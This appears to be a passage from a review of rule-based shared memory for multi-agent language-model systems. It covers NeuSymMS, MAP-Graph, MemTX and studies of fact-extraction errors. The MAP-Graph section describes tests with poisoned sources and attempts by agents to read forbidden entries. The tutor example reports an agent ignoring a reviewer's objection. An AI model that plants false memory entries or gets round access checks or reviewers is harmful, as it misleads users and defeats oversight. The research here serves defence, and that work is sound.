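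Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a modern version on 300 questions about 100 invented cases. Their system made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best alternative. Most of the improvement came from a language model that checked whether a question assumed an outdated fact. Without that check, errors on the 100 questions of this kind rose from 3 to 50. When the system did not flag dependent conclusions, total errors rose only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057). Each case had six old memories and the system retrieved five entries at a time, so the model usually received the new fact anyway. Flagging could matter more in a store with thousands of entries.

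People had also supplied the links between facts and conclusions. Given the true links, a program can identify the affected conclusions perfectly, and the one in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) found all of them in two sets of tests. But working agents would have to record the links themselves. They could log what they read before writing something, though *MemShift* (2026) warns that such a log is not a sound list of dependencies. An agent may read ten entries but use only one, which leads the system to flag conclusions that are fine. It may also rely on something nobody logged, so the system fails to flag an affected conclusion.

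A rule of this kind can only compare triples that share a subject and a relation. *TRACE* describes tests in which one agent left a team, four others changed the shared information, and the first then returned. When the changes included explicit replacements, ordinary storage rules were enough, and the more elaborate TRACE system brought no consistent gain. Harder conflicts, in which a change only implies that an older entry no longer holds, still need a neural network's judgement. For these, TRACE used a language model to judge the connection, and accuracy was 18.5 to 27.5 points higher than with the best of the simpler policies.

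### Shared graphs in use

Companies already sell the storage for such systems. Neo4j's *Cross-agent memory sharing* explains how several agents can use one knowledge graph and describes the limits of this approach. Giving each conversation its own identifier does not make it private. Agents can still work from different information, because they query different parts of the graph or read it before extraction has finished. If two agents describe the same thing at the same time, the software may not merge the results correctly, which can stop the conflict rule from working. For example, if the store lists "First Denver Bank" and "FDB" as separate subjects, the rule will not detect a conflict between a new fact about one and an old fact about the other.

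Some designers go further and have agents exchange everything in a formal language. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering work, agents share typed records that include units, sources and uncertainty. A record can also contain output from a neural network, such as a numerical representation of an ambiguous phrase. Agents may use this output to search, but the rule engine never uses it as evidence that a record is valid.

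### NeuSymMS

Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam (2026), in *NeuSymMS*, describe one of the clearest combinations of a language model with a rule engine. After each exchange with a user, a small language model extracts up to ten triples and gives each a confidence between 0 and 1. The rest is the job of CLIPS, an expert system tool that NASA originally developed. Its rules work as follows:

- They discard triples with a confidence below 0.3 and exact copies of stored ones.
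- They sort the others into nine categories, such as personal facts, skills and tasks.
- If a relation allows one value, as "works at" does, the newest value replaces the old one. If it allows several, as "speaks" does, the store keeps them all.
- Personal facts, preferences, instructions and skills go straight into long-term memory. Other facts get there after three uses, and the system deactivates them if nobody uses them within 24 hours.

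Deactivated facts stay in the database, and people can inspect the reason given for each decision. Both are advantages over asking a language model to clean up its own notes.

One of the paper's own examples shows the weak point. The store records that a user works at Meta and lives in Menlo Park. The user then mentions a new job at Google in Mountain View. The language model extracts from this that the user works at Google and, with a confidence of 0.85, that the user lives in Mountain View. The rules retract Menlo Park and save Mountain View as long-term knowledge. Sultan and colleagues present this as a successful correction, but the user never mentioned moving. The two towns are a few miles apart, so the user may well still live in Menlo Park, and the store probably lost a true fact even though every rule worked as intended.

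The comparison of values can also fail. To allow for variant spellings, the system treats two values as the same if their text is at least 85% similar. "April 14, 2026" and "April 15, 2026" differ by only one character, so they count as the same value, and the rule would miss a flight's move to the next day.

Nobody has published a test of NeuSymMS, either with several agents or across one user's sessions, and Sultan and colleagues leave measurement to future work. The design has separate scopes for facts about a user, an agent and a group of agents working together, but it automatically adds only facts about the user to the agents' prompts. It is therefore mainly a memory of one user that different agents can consult, and less a store in which agents build on each other's findings.

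### MAP-Graph

*MAP-Graph* instead addresses who may use an entry and for what purpose. It does not resolve contradictions or mark older entries as replaced. Its main idea is to separate permission from trust. Permission is a yes-or-no check that comes first, so an agent can never get a forbidden entry, however well the entry matches the question. Trust is a number that lowers an entry's rank without removing it.

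Both follow an entry through summaries. A summary of two entries is open only to agents that could read both. Its trust is a product of several factors, which depend on the original sources, the number of times agents have rewritten the content and the reliability of the writer. Suppose a customer's email has a trust of 0.8 and an agent stores a summary of it. MAP-Graph multiplies 0.8 by 0.87 for the rewriting and by 0.95 for the agent, which gives 0.66. Before an agent acts, a second check compares this with a threshold:

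| Use of the summary | Trust needed | Ordinary email (0.66) | Email labelled untrusted (0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question | 0.30 | Allowed | Stopped |
| Low- or medium-risk action | 0.60 | Allowed | Stopped |
| High-risk action, such as a payment | 0.85 | Stopped | Stopped |

The researchers tested the system on 2,700 invented tasks from office work, software engineering and research assistance. In each task, four agents based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B took turns and then proposed an action. Some tasks contained a poisoned source, a private entry or a withdrawn permission. A decision counted as a success if the system allowed a permissible action or stopped an impermissible one in any way.

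| System | Success | Success on harmless tasks | Impermissible actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 65.5% | 84.3% | 28.8% |
| Shared memory, search only | 67.3% | 88.8% | 28.4% |
| Labels on each entry, but no tracing of its ancestors | 74.7% | 88.0% | 20.8% |
| MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 90.2% | 1.5% |

The scores in the first column make every system look better than it is, because a program that stopped everything would score 64.4%. The other two columns are more informative, and MAP-Graph did best on both. It chose exactly the right response in 72.7% of cases, for instance redacting a detail instead of blocking the whole action. In the other 737 cases, it chose a safe response of the wrong kind 601 times, stopped something harmless 95 times and let through something it should have stopped 41 times.

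When the researchers removed the permission check, the success rate rose slightly, to 96.0%, and no private information reached the final output, but every observed attempt to read a forbidden entry succeeded. The agents did better because they had more information, and the later check on actions hid the breach, so someone who tested only the final results would have preferred the version without access control.

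MAP-Graph's results show what rules can do when tasks come with correct labels for ownership, trust and poisoning. An airline using such rules would first have to find out that a particular email was false. The agents also worked together for only one round, and the store was emptied before the next task.

### Rules for conflicts, permissions and repair

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these functions. Agents write records consisting of an entity, an attribute and a value, and each record starts as a draft that other agents normally cannot see. If a draft conflicts with a stored value, the system applies a set of rules. It rejects the draft as out of date if the agent began it before the latest correction, however much authority its source has. Otherwise the source with more authority wins, and if two different sources have equal authority, the system holds the draft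 for a person to review. When somebody retracts a record, MemTX withdraws the beliefs derived from it, sets aside affected summaries for rebuilding, and lists any action that cannot be undone, such as a refund.

The researchers used a program to check 5.5 million possible states of a small version of MemTX, with four records and three simultaneous changes. The program found no case in which a retraction missed a recorded dependent. The same kind of checking had earlier exposed a bug of this sort. The researchers also compared MemTX with eight alternatives on 90 scripted cases. MemTX came first with four of five language models and roughly tied with the best alternative on the strongest model. It was the only method that caused no downstream harm with any of the five. However, the researchers wrote these cases around the failures that MemTX is designed to prevent. They also state that MemTX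 never repairs a derivation that nobody recorded.

### The tutor and the reviewer

Kricheli (2025), in *Adaptive Agents, Reliable Learning*, describes an experience at the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies in which one agent explained Newton's laws to a high school student and another reviewed the explanation. The instructor agent confused inertia with momentum. When the reviewer pointed out an inconsistency, the instructor only rephrased the mistake, and the two agents reinforced it. Kricheli argues that a symbolic base of physics principles would have let the reviewer identify the exact contradiction and demand a correction.

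Inertia is an object's resistance to changes in its motion, and mass measures it. Momentum is mass times velocity. A parked car has inertia but no momentum, so if the instructor had written that a parked car has no inertia, a rule could have caught the mistake. People would have written and checked the principles in advance, which avoids the errors that come from extracting facts from conversations.

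But a language model would still have to translate the instructor's sentence before any rule could apply. If the sentence were "inertia is mass times velocity", a model might translate it as the definition of momentum, since that makes the statement true. The check would then pass, but the student would still read the wrong word. Models that translate mathematics into Lean silently correct errors in this way.

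The reviewer had noticed that something was wrong, but the explanation went through because nothing stopped the instructor from ignoring the objection. A rule that withholds an explanation until the reviewer withdraws its objection would have addressed this without requiring any knowledge of physics, although the reviewer might then have accepted the rephrased mistake. A definition and a counterexample would have made that less likely. Kricheli did not test any of these remedies.

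### Well-formed false facts

The argument for combining rules with a shared memory is that rules expose contradictions and the shared memory makes corrections available to everyone. This depends on the model extracting facts correctly, just as a proof checker's guarantee depends on a faithful translation into formal language. If the model extracts a fact incorrectly, it produces a well-formed triple that looks the same as a correct one.

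Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, measured how often this happens. They wrote long conversations between an AI assistant and 20 simulated users, with nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should pick up, and had GPT-4o grade the results. These are the figures for the shorter of two sets of conversations:

| System | Facts found | Accuracy of everything stored | Updates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
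| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 74.0% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 75.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 94.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 37.5% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 82.5% |

The accuracy figures are low partly because the researchers planted false details that the assistant mentioned and the user never confirmed. Accuracy was between 86% and 92% for entries that corresponded to a fact the system was meant to store. Some of the remaining errors reversed the meaning. For example, one user had disliked parrots but then became fascinated by them, and the system stored that the user dislikes parrots. These figures are for 2025 versions of the products, and newer ones may do better.

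Missed updates weaken the argument just as much. The systems almost never made a wrong update, but they often made none because they had not extracted the earlier fact, and a conflict rule needs that fact to compare with the new one. Mem0's graph version did no better on this than its plain version, so storing facts as a graph does not help much if the extraction stays the same.

Even correct extraction loses detail. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) reports that extracted facts lost 14.5% more of the information needed for answers than the original dialogue did. Extraction can easily drop a hedge, turning "I think the limit may be $300 now" into (refund limit, is, $300).

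Rules can make an extraction error worse. If a rule lets a false triple replace a true one, agents see only the false one, and *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* found that a false entry does less harm when the store also holds the true one. Inference also compounds errors. If 86% of facts are right and errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on three facts has only a 64% chance that all three are right.

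A language model may also accept bad input that a simpler program would reject. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a language-model extractor accepted corrupted records that fixed text patterns had rejected. The resulting harm was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

One defence is to check each extracted fact against its source. In *MemTxn*, Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a simple symbolic test that requires every word of the extracted value to appear in the cited passage, in the same order. In their evaluation, it accepted all 60 correct facts and rejected all 179 that the researchers had corrupted by adding a negation, swapping words or substituting new ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 72 of the 179 corrupted facts.

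The test catches these changes because each of them breaks the word order or adds a word. It would not have caught the error about Mountain View, because those two words appear in the user's message and the test checks only the value, not whether the user works or lives there. It also passes a value that leaves out a negation, since the remaining words are in order. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not establish who did what to whom, or whether the source is true. The problem resembles a reasoning shortcut.

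### The missing comparison

To find out whether rules and sharing are better together, researchers would have to vary them separately. No published experiment seems to have done so fully. The tests of MAP-Graph come close, because they also included agents with private memories and no rules:

| | Private memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 69.2% | 67.3% |
| With rules | Not tested | 95.0% |

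Shared memory without rules did slightly worse than private memory overall, but better on harmless tasks (88.8% against 86.0%). Adding rules greatly improved the shared memory's results. However, private memory was not measured with the same checks on trust and actions, so the benefit of sharing under rules is unknown.

In *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), groups of three agents spent 30 game days in separate copies of the video game Minecraft and kept their lessons in graphs. When the agents shared a graph in which a language model merged similar lessons, 6 of 30 obtained obsidian, which takes many steps to get. Without sharing, 2 did. When the agents shared their lessons unmerged, none did. This suggests that sharing helps only if something organises the lessons, but the difference between 6 and 2 could easily be due to chance. So could the difference between 6 and none, since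 the six successes came from only four of ten groups. Because a language model did the merging, the experiment provides little evidence about explicit rules. It also didn't test private, unorganised notes.

A proper test would run all four combinations (with or without rules, and with private or shared memory) using the same language model, tasks and computing budget. Suppose rules raised accuracy by 5 points with private memory and by 13 with shared memory. The extra 8 points would be the benefit of combining rules with sharing. Detecting this benefit takes about four times as many runs as detecting an equally large effect of rules or sharing by itself, which may be one reason nobody has run such a test.

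The researchers should also measure how often agents act on a fact, not just whether the store contains it. In *When Does Memory Help?*, agents received the correct value in 55 cases and acted on it in only 30. The researchers should run each version with rules twice, once with facts that a language model extracted and once with facts that people had checked. If the rules helped only with the checked facts, improving extraction would be more urgent than improving the rules.
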